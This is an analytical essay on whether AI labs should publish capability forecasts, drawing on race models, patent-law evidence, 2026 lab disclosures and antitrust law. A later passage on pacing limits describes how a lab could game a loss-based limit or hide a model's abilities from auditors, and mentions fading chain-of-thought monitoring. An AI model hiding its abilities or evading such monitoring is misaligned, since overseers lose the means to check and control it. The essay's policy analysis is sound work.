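A rival that hears about a lab's progress may work harder to catch up, or may decide that it can't and spend its money on something else. Suppose a rival expects to reach the hacking ability in 16 months, or in 11 if it spends an extra $2 billion. If the lab forecasts that it will get there in 12 months, spending the money might put the rival ahead. If the lab forecasts three months, the rival would still be eight months late after spending the money, so it may decide not to spend it.

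News that a rival is ahead makes a lab speed up its own research if it can still catch up, and discourages it from trying if it can't. Economists have modelled both cases, and much of their disagreement comes from what they assume about the lead.

### A model of safety warnings

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China models a lab deciding whether to warn the public about a danger. The model covers existing hazards, not forecasts, but it shows in detail how a message meant for defenders can affect a rival.

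The lab knows three things that nobody else does: whether its tests have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability, whether its research is advanced, and how much effort a report would take. That effort might include outside checks and removing details that would help attackers. A warning must include proof, so only a lab with such evidence can publish one, though it may choose to stay silent.

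A warning certifies only that the hazard is real. Defenders respond by patching software or tightening access, which makes an accident less likely. But the rival also learns that the lab is more likely to be advanced, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of projects produce evidence of a hazard. Of these, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the others. The rival therefore puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 22 percent before the warning and 70 percent after it.

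The rival then chooses between its planned pace and a faster one. Going faster is worth 10 to the rival if the lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't, minus 3 in either case. Once a warning has confirmed the hazard, going faster also adds 3 in expected accident losses, so the rival will go faster only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the lab is advanced.

If every lab with evidence had to publish it, that chance would be 70 percent and the rival would always pursue. But these labs can choose whether to publish. An advanced lab loses 3 if the rival pursues, while a less advanced lab loses only 1, because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead. Advanced labs therefore stay silent more often. The rival knows this, so it infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a legally required one.

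Suppose a lab gains 4 from a warning and loses between 0 and 12 by reporting, with every amount equally likely. If the rival never pursued, a third of advanced labs with evidence would warn, as would a third of the others with evidence. Advanced labs would send 70 percent of the warnings, which would make pursuit worthwhile. If the rival always pursued, 8 percent of advanced labs with evidence would warn, along with 25 percent of the others. Advanced labs would then send 44 percent of the warnings, too few to make pursuit worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival pursues after 60.61 percent of warnings, which keeps the advanced labs' share at 60 percent.

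The table compares this case with a higher return on reporting, and with one in which labs can also report confidentially to defenders.

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs with evidence that report it | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25%, about a third of them confidentially |
| Other labs with evidence that report it | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
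| Chance of pursuit after a public warning | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

The changes in the last row are small compared with the 3.6 percent chance of an accident without any warnings, partly because few projects lead to a warning. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size. Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and each pursuit raises it by 4, so public warnings reduce risk only if fewer than three in four trigger pursuit.

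A government that wanted more warnings might raise the return on reporting by paying labs to issue them. In the example, this produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to trigger pursuit. Accident risk is lowest at a return of about 2.5, and public warnings do more harm than good when the return is above 4.95. An official who studied only the published warnings could easily miss this, because the share that comes from advanced labs doesn't change for returns up to 6.6.

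In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk if labs receive no outside reward for sending them. A lab would also suffer from an accident, so it has no incentive to send a warning that makes one more likely. But publicity that attracts customers counts as an outside reward and would remove this guarantee.

The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. An advanced lab gains 0.25 by going public, but loses 3 if the rival pursues. It will go public only if the chance of pursuit is no more than 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33 percent. If the rival pursued more often than that, every advanced lab would switch to the confidential channel, and the remaining public warnings would come from labs that weren't worth chasing. This assumes that the rival never sees a confidential report.

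### When the warning is a forecast

In the hacking case, the lab has no proof to publish because the model doesn't exist yet. The lab could exaggerate its forecast to impress investors or to persuade rivals to give up. A sensible rival would therefore trust a forecast less than a verified warning.

But a forecast reveals more about progress if the rival believes it. Suppose Ding's rival hears the hacking forecast and becomes 90 percent sure that the lab is advanced. It also puts the chance of the hazard at 70 percent, so its expected accident losses from going faster are 2.1 instead of 3. Overall, it expects to gain 9 and lose 5.1 by going faster, a net gain of 3.9. After a legally required warning, its net gain would be only 1.

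With these numbers, a rival could think the lab is probably bluffing and still have reason to speed up. Without a forecast, the rival would lose 1.4 by pursuing. If it assumes the forecast is either honest or completely uninformative, it should pursue if it thinks the forecast has more than about a 26 percent chance of being honest.

A forecast also gives rivals more time to catch up than a warning about an existing model would, which makes pursuit more likely.

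A forecast could help defenders less or more than a warning would. It doesn't identify a specific flaw to patch, so suppose it lowers the chance of an accident by only 1 percentage point. If pursuit still adds 4 points, publishing makes people safer only if fewer than one in four forecasts trigger pursuit. But if a year's notice lets hospitals finish repairs they couldn't finish after a warning, the benefit might be 5 points, and publishing would reduce risk even if every rival sped up.

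Ding's argument for a confidential channel is at least as strong for forecasts, since a rival can learn more from a public forecast than from a public warning. Officials would still have to judge whether the forecast was honest.

### When news of a lead discourages rivals

The rival can still catch up with Ding's advanced lab. If it couldn't, advanced labs would be the most eager to share their forecasts.

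*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that must each make two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and its effort determines its chance of a breakthrough at any moment. If the firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthroughs works less hard after its rival makes one, while a firm with one breakthrough works harder once its rival also has one.

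The effects can be large. Suppose the patent is worth 1, effort costs half its square, and the firms hardly discount the future. Kocourek's equations then give each firm an effort of 0.36 at the start. When one firm makes a breakthrough, the other cuts its effort to 0.25. The leader works at 0.38, but raises its effort to 0.67 if the other firm catches up.

Firms often hide their progress, so Kocourek also considers a race in which a firm can prove it has made its first breakthrough without giving away any technology. If research is hard, the firm reveals its success at once, because the rival probably still has a long way to go and may be discouraged. If research is easy, it keeps quiet, because the rival will soon catch up and would then work harder. At moderate difficulty, each firm would rather wait for the other to reveal first. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other never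 reveals its own.

Both firms expect to do better when they can choose whether to disclose than when disclosure is impossible or compulsory. This gives firms a reason to oppose compulsory disclosure, but the model doesn't include accidents or defenders.

Ding describes two newer papers on deterrence. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show a goal is feasible but also that the firm is further ahead, and find that firms disclose them when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis and colleagues describe the same tension in innovation contests, where competitors' progress reduces doubt about whether a project is possible but can make those who are behind try less hard.

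A shared forecast of AI's hacking ability could speed up some rivals and hold back others. A rival that had doubted AI would ever break into well-defended networks might start a project, while one that was already trying but was far behind might stop.

Deterrence works best when the winner takes everything, as with a patent. But a lab that develops a capability second can still sell it, so even a rival that expects to lose has a reason to continue. Kocourek cites Hörner (2004) on a race that never ends, in which a firm earns money for as long as it leads. Competition in that race isn't necessarily fiercest when the firms are closest. AI development resembles this race more than a race for one patent. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so few leads look impossible to catch, and rivals seem likelier to speed up than hold back for now. That could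 change if the acceleration of AI research lets one lab pull steadily away.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can also discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way, which slows innovation overall. They see the slowdown as a drawback, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome it, though the secrecy would also leave defenders uninformed.

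### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Rivals can also respond to news by cutting corners on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, where each team could improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. They were surprised to find that information could increase the danger. Their result depends on the assumption that the best-performing team always wins.

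Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI, and safety work reduces each one's performance in the race. State 1, with performance k₁, beats state 2, with performance k₂, with probability:

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The race's decisiveness, m, is how much a small lead matters. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

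If the states know each other's capabilities, the risk they take depends on the gap between them. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If each state then values the other's safe success at a tenth of its own, a stronger state with a capability lead of 0.1 accepts an 89 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.45 it accepts 50 percent, and with a lead of 0.9 or more it takes no risk. A state that knows only its own capability can't adjust to the gap.

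Making capabilities public is therefore dangerous when the states are close and helpful when they are far apart. Averaged over all possible gaps, whether it raises or lowers risk depends on decisiveness. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

In the model, a race between states that don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one between states that do, and is often safer, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help. By that reasoning, a private forecast could make a race riskier even before anyone shares it. But the model leaves out the use of forecasts to plan safeguards, which is a large part of why labs make them.

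Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. Training a larger language model by a familiar method fits that description fairly well. But DeepSeek V3 surprised most employees of American labs, which suggests that having more resources doesn't guarantee a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to measure, so their model can't show whether publishing forecasts would make the current race safer.

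The paper illustrates the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." He was exaggerating to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

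Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved that it was ahead. Yet the United States also sped up after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which nobody could dismiss as a boast, and put its own satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the two countries were close in the space race, whereas the missile gap seemed large. That distinction would have been harder to draw in 1957. Still, a capability forecast is more like Khrushchev's claim than Sputnik because rivals can't check it, and his claim did not deter anyone.

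These race models usually assume a fixed level of visibility between rivals. Ding puts the work of Biais, Landier and Vives (2026) on the AI race in this group, along with that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Both study how visibility affects risk-taking and restraint, whereas in Ding's model the lab decides what its rival can see.

Companies might also agree to be open before they know who is ahead. Ding, Baik and Kim (2025) find that two competing firms would both commit in advance to disclosing what they invest in research, whether they compete on quantity or price. Because they commit beforehand, neither can wait to see whether the news is favorable before deciding to disclose it. They also disclose only spending, which reveals less than a forecast of what the spending will achieve.

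Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find another reason to commit to openness. Two firms can develop slowly together, each keeping to the slow pace as long as everything it sees suggests that the other is too. But a firm could cheat until its rival noticed. If the agreed pace were half of full speed and detection took six months, the cheating firm would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it. This result assumes that both firms would rather go slowly if they could trust each other, whereas Ding's rival has no agreement to protect.

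The closest model to an exchange of forecasts may be the one in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and colleagues. Each firm receives its own uncertain signal about whether a risky project is worthwhile, and the firms compete to invest first. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, competition uses up all the profit, and publishing the signals does not affect welfare. If the firms differ in how much they disclose, welfare is highest when they differ the most, and a policy that pushes all of them to disclose more can backfire, especially when competition is severe.

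This suggests that requiring every lab to disclose is not necessarily better than disclosure by one. When the firms choose their own disclosure policies, a moderate subsidy works best, because it leads some to disclose and others not to. But the model is about investment under uncertainty and leaves out third parties who need a warning, such as hospitals, so a rule that looks wasteful in the model could still be worthwhile for society.

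### What happened when patent applications became public sooner

The best evidence on how companies respond to rivals' disclosures comes from patents. Before late 2000, an American inventor could keep a patent application secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average. Under the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, the patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Applicants could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer new inventions.

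In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) measured the law's effects using 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin" application for the same invention in Europe, where the patent office had long published applications after 18 months. Because the twins described the same invention, a change in how inventors used the American version but not the European one was probably due to the law. In the 2023 version, Hegde and colleagues estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

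Later patents cited the American applications 14.7 percent more often over the following ten years, and the first few citations came 25 to 29 percent sooner. Very similar patents became less alike, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that they wasted less effort repeating other people's work. Companies also seem to have spent more on research. A company's research spending rose by 4 percent for every 16 months or so that the law sped up publication in its fields. Hegde and colleagues estimate that raising the American research tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points would have had a similar effect.

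These averages combine gains and losses. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, used the same law to separate them. Innovation rose at companies whose rivals had to reveal more, and fell at companies whose own inventions became visible to competitors. This gives some support to the argument that a lab that publishes alone helps its rivals and harms itself, and that a common rule would let it learn from their disclosures in return.

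*Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* also finds that citations rose after the law, but it doesn't find that knowledge spread much more widely. Inventors mostly learned more about technologies they already followed and had the skills to use. If the same is true of AI, rival labs could benefit from a published forecast sooner than hospitals, which don't have staff watching for forecasts.

Companies sometimes responded to earlier disclosure by making a deal. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* finds that publication led to licensing agreements in the biomedical industry about 10 months sooner on average. An AI company that reads a convincing forecast of a rival's model might likewise arrange to buy access to that model instead of building its own. Race models in which a company can only speed up or hold back leave out this option.

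Patent evidence probably overstates how much a forecast would help rivals technically, because a patent application has to explain how to make the invention, while a lab can publish a forecast's conclusion without its method. But it may understate the risk that rivals will pursue the same ability. A patent protects the inventor against copying, and applicants can later claim royalties for use of the invention after publication. Rivals can pursue an ability that a lab has forecast without paying the lab. Hegde and colleagues also found the largest responses in industries where more applicants had chosen to keep their applications secret. AI labs value secrecy highly too, so their rivals might respond strongly.

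### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026 rumours set off a large research effort at OpenAI. According to Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI turned to the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, after hearing that somebody had solved two of them. It later realised that the rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had made significant progress on one of the six, a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but hadn't published it.

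OpenAI started work on September 1 and announced a proof on September 8, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a group of 10,000 AI agents running on a model that was not publicly available. The agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to the OpenAI account quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Willison estimates that all the agents' output, including their work on other problems, would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

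This is a clear case of pursuit. OpenAI says it had heard only a conclusion, from an unofficial source, and responded within days. The rumour might have put OpenAI off, since it suggested that somebody else had already won, but another team could still be the first to publish a proof.

The case is weaker evidence about the hacking forecast. OpenAI already had a model that could solve the problem and only had to run it, whereas a rival that wanted a new hacking ability might need months of training and far more money. Axios also reports questions about what part the outside mathematicians' unpublished research played. If details of their work helped OpenAI, the episode would show more about what a rival can do with leaked evidence than about the effect of sharing a conclusion alone.

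### The Mythos Preview warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the flaws. A week later, OpenAI expanded its programme that gives trusted users access to AI for cybersecurity. In an interview, OpenAI's Sam Altman described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing".

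The timing is consistent with a warning provoking rivals, but doesn't show that the warning caused OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had started the programme in February and might have planned to expand it anyway. Wider access for defenders is also different from faster capabilities research, and could make an accident less likely. Ding notes that public records are not enough to tell whether OpenAI changed its release schedule because of the announcement.

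Even if it did, something other than the warning might have been the cause. Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark results at the same time, so OpenAI could read about its rival's progress directly instead of inferring it from the danger. Altman's remark shows that a competitor can treat a safety warning as an advertisement for the model, and Ding's rival learns from a warning in the same way. To find out whether such a rival then speeds up, Ding suggests comparing what it does after a warning with the compute and release plans it already had.

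## What coordination a shared forecast makes possible

Two labs racing each other may both prefer a slower race, but each might refuse to slow down alone because the other could pull ahead. A shared forecast can help if it convinces both labs that the danger is close enough for racing to hurt them too.

### A game of restraint

Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or hold back, and let p be the chance that a dangerous capability is near. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A lab that races alone wins most of the market, which is worth 5, while two labs that race share it and get 2 each. But if the capability is near and either lab races, there is a disaster and each lab loses 8. The table shows each choice's expected payoff for a lab.

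| | The other lab holds back | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −8p |
| Race | 5 − 8p | 2 − 8p |

At p = 0.1, a lab does better by racing whatever the other lab does. It gets 4.2 instead of 3 if the other lab holds back, and 1.2 instead of −0.8 if the other lab races. Both labs therefore race and get 1.2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now a forecast convinces both labs that p is 0.5. Racing against a lab that holds back earns only 1, so each lab does better by holding back if the other does too. This is true only when p is above 0.25. Below that, a lab does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

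Comparing the two rows of the table also shows that a lab should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other lab will do the same is above 1/(4p). That threshold is 83 percent at p = 0.3, 50 percent at p = 0.5, and 36 percent at p = 0.7.

This is why each lab must know that the other has the forecast. If one lab believes p is 0.5 but its rival still believes 0.1, the rival will race, so the first lab should race too. Sending the rival a private message may not solve the problem. If the sender sees only a 40 percent chance that the rival read and believed the message, the sender should still race at p = 0.5. Even a rival that believed the message will race if it guesses that the sender has these doubts.

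*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that asking for a reply doesn't necessarily help. Two players confirm each other's messages automatically, but every message has a small chance of getting lost. They never cooperate, however many confirmations get through. The same thing can happen here at p = 0.5. A lab still waiting for a reply knows that either its own message or the reply got lost, and the first is slightly more likely. It is therefore just under 50 percent sure that the rival got the message, slightly less than it needs to be.

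Publishing the forecast avoids this problem because each lab knows the other can see it. A government that receives forecasts confidentially from several labs would have to tell each lab what the others know before the labs could coordinate this way.

Publishing the forecast still doesn't produce an agreement. At p = 0.5, a lab that expects its rival to race loses 2 by racing and 4 by holding back, so two labs that fully accept the forecast can keep racing. Each needs a reason to expect the other to hold back, such as a public limit that outsiders can check. Coordination gets harder with more labs. If there are five, and one racing lab is enough to cause the disaster, each lab depends on the other four to hold back. If each of those four is 80 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 41 percent.

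A reassuring forecast can also end existing restraint. Two labs that put p at 0.3 and hold back get 3 each. If a new forecast lowers p to 0.2, a lab would earn 3.4 by racing alone, so both race and get 0.4 each, which leaves them worse off even though the danger has fallen.

Whether publishing helps on average therefore depends on what the labs are already doing. If they hold back at p = 0.3, and the forecast is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, publishing it lowers each lab's expected payoff from 3 to 2.1. If they race at p = 0.2, and the forecast has a three in four chance of being 10 percent and is otherwise 50 percent, publishing it raises the payoff from 0.4 to 1.65, provided they manage to hold back when it is 50 percent. Publishing only the alarming forecasts would not work for long, because labs would learn to infer that an unpublished forecast was reassuring.

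### When people rely too much on a public forecast

A forecast that everyone can see may also have too much influence. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who want to act on the truth but also want to act like one another. Each person has some private evidence, and they all see the same public signal. That signal helps them predict what others will do as well as what is true, so they give it more weight than its accuracy deserves:

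weight on the public signal = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of each person's private evidence, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.

For example, suppose a software firm's own evidence suggests AI will be able to break into its products in 24 months, while a lab publishes a forecast of 12 months. If the two estimates are equally precise and the firm cares only about being right, it should plan for 18 months. If r is 0.75, because customers compare the firm's security with that of other firms, the firm gives the public forecast a weight of 0.8 and plans for 14.4 months. Every other firm does much the same, so if the lab is wrong, they all make the same mistake.

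This can make a public forecast worse than none. With r at 0.75 and private evidence of precision 1, the average squared error is 1 without a public forecast. A public forecast an eighth as precise as the private evidence raises the error to 1.33. One half as precise leaves it at 1, and one equally precise cuts it to 0.68.

Svensson (2006) replied in *Social Value of Public Information: Comment* that the harmful case is unusual. Whatever the value of r, making a public signal slightly more precise does harm only if private evidence is more than eight times as precise as the signal. A public signal at least as precise as the private evidence is always better than none. He concluded that the model mostly supports transparency.

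Svensson's reply applies well to hospitals, which usually know much less about future AI than a leading lab does. Rival labs have good evidence of their own and might follow a vague public statement mainly because they expect the other labs to follow it, so the reply applies less well to them.

Morris and Shin also assume that society gains nothing when people match one another's actions, but in the restraint game it gains a lot. Angeletos and Pavan (2004) study investment that pays off more when others invest too, and find that clearer public information generally improves welfare as long as there is only one stable outcome. If there are two, as there are for the two labs at p = 0.5, clearer public information can help people settle on either the good one or the bad one.

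### When competing firms want to share

Economists have also asked whether competing firms would choose to share what they know even when no disaster threatens them. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, studies two firms that sell similar products and are each unsure how strong demand will be. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, each does better by keeping its information private, because revealing strong demand encourages its rival to produce more, which pushes the price down. If they compete on price, each does better by sharing, because a rival that learns of strong demand will charge more.

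Gal-Or reached the same conclusion about quantity competition in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985). A year later, in *Information Transmission*, she found that the results reverse when firms are unsure about their own costs rather than demand. Firms that compete on quantity then want to share, because a rival that learns of a firm's low costs will produce less.

Labs compete partly on quantity, by choosing how much computing capacity to build. A forecast that customers will want much more AI is about demand, so a lab would rather keep it private. A forecast that its own next model will be unusually cheap to run is closer to news about costs, which a lab might be happy to announce. Many capability forecasts contain both kinds of news, so these economic models don't settle whether a lab would share them.

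The firms' interests can also conflict with everyone else's. Vives finds that better information about demand benefits society when firms compete on quantity, but those firms prefer not to share it. Firms that compete on price are willing to share the information, even though in that case it harms society.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the kind of data that labs had mostly kept private, in order to discuss slowing down. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had warned that researchers were losing one of their main ways of checking on models, reading the chain of thought a model writes out as it works. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

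On September 29, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman later pointed out that labs had also agreed under the accord to establish safety standards, and he thought discussing perplexity could help with this.

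On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

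Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," that labs would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In the passage quoted by Davidmanheim, his example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects further transformative capabilities from models in the range of 0.68 to 0.7, and he wanted labs to agree how to evaluate these models by the time anyone first uses them.

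In the restraint game, a limit like this could give labs a reason to expect restraint from one another, because they would know where everyone was supposed to stop and what had to happen before anyone continued. Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

Mowshowitz collected the first reactions. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would do the same, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. He thought the figures would not need to be comparable between labs at first, because the change from model to model within a lab matters most early on.

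Anthropic's Kaplan answered on December 4. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, added Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.
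- A lab can change the number by changing its training mix or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that labs could spend a pause finding better ways to train. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

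The exchange took 12 days and made both labs' curves public, so each lab knows what the other has seen. Neither company committed in its article to stop at a particular loss.

### What rivals could learn from the curves

OpenAI's recent speed is probably the most useful information for a rival. Cotra and Denain date the start of the faster decline to February 2026. If that decline continued, a lab at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in a little under five months and 0.68 in just over six. At the earlier rate it would have taken roughly three years. A rival can therefore use OpenAI's past measurements to estimate roughly when it will reach the range that Pachocki considers important.

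The curve also indicates where OpenAI's improvements came from. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from the later stages of training. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and an unreleased internal model is further ahead than GPT-6.2. A rival that had given up on large gains from pretraining would learn that OpenAI had found some, and roughly when.

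A rival would not learn how OpenAI got its results, because the published figures don't include its training methods, data or compute. The rival also can't run the same test on its own models, because the test uses OpenAI's private code. Anthropic likewise measured its losses on its own code, so only the slopes of the two labs' curves are comparable.

Even on the same text, the comparison would be distorted because the labs split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. The second looks much closer to any fixed limit although it is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, and in reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI staff said an adjustment would not be hard. He still thought a lab making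 a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule was unfair to them.

The trend may be less reliable than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. A rival that sped up because of the curve could be responding partly to a measurement error.

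### Limits that depend on shared data

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which labs would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They support it, though they prefer other ways of slowing down.

The first concern is that labs could cheat. A lab could train a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Whenever a Z appeared in the test, the model would give it a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, so the model would pass whatever the limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but a lab could try something subtler, such as training on data that makes the loss worse in a way that is hard to undo. Auditors would then have to read the lab's training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden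 abilities. If a lab changed its training objective for other reasons, it might be unclear whether that counted as cheating.

Labs would also keep discovering better training methods they were not allowed to use. If a limit lasted a year and research continued at the recent pace, a lab could very quickly cut its loss by about 0.156 once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and warn that a lab could exploit it by breaking the agreement, or that thieves could pass the methods to others. In the restraint game, the overhang makes cheating more tempting. If the payoff from racing alone were 7 instead of 5, labs would have a reason to hold back only when p was above 0.5, twice the earlier threshold.

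The authors think an overhang does more harm than good only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would reduce the overhang by also limiting research on pretraining methods. They think existing models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need to cover more than pretraining. They support Pachocki's proposal only if a reasonable third party judges whether labs comply. That party could test every lab's models on one shared dataset, which would make the figures comparable without labs showing each other their code.

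Zach Stein-Perlman was more critical in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He thought a lab could easily raise its loss while barely harming the abilities it cared about. He also doubted that anyone would soon have strong evidence that it was safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit tied to a safety milestone.

He preferred to limit the compute that labs use for research. Dean and Larsen describe how outsiders could check such a limit. Each company would log all its computing work, classify it by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the figures. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so readers could judge whether it was classifying them honestly.

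Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive them. That would be accurate enough to confirm their example of a cut from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, but not an agreed cut from 66 to 62 percent, which a company could ignore undetected.

A rival can learn how hard a lab is trying from its compute reports and how far it has got from its loss curves. But neither source gives the probability that a dangerous capability is near, which is p in the restraint game. Labs that shared every measurement could still disagree about whether it was time to stop.

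### Why competition law makes this risky

American and European law both forbid competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and sharing future plans can make such an agreement easier or serve as evidence of one. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the effects of an information exchange before deciding whether it is illegal. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court said it is more suspicious when the information is current or future rather than old, describes particular companies rather than averages, and is exchanged privately rather than publicly. A lab that privately told a rival when it expected its next model to cross a threshold would raise suspicion on all three counts.

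Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition.

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development." The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information about future prices or quantities as illegal even without proof of their effects. A company that only receives such information can also be liable, because the law presumes that it will use the information unless it publicly objects.

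In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an arrangement uncomfortably close to a pacing agreement. They and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The carmakers' restraint left people with dirtier air, whereas labs would hold back to protect people. European law allows companies to argue that an agreement benefits consumers, but they have to show that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains.

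### Safer ways to share

Belfield thinks publication should avoid competition concerns, as reporting to a government does. OpenAI and Anthropic published their curves, which mostly describe models that already existed, so the exchange looks fairly safe. Kaplan also says labs could adopt the proposed limits individually, which is legally safer than an agreement but gives each lab less assurance about what the others will do.

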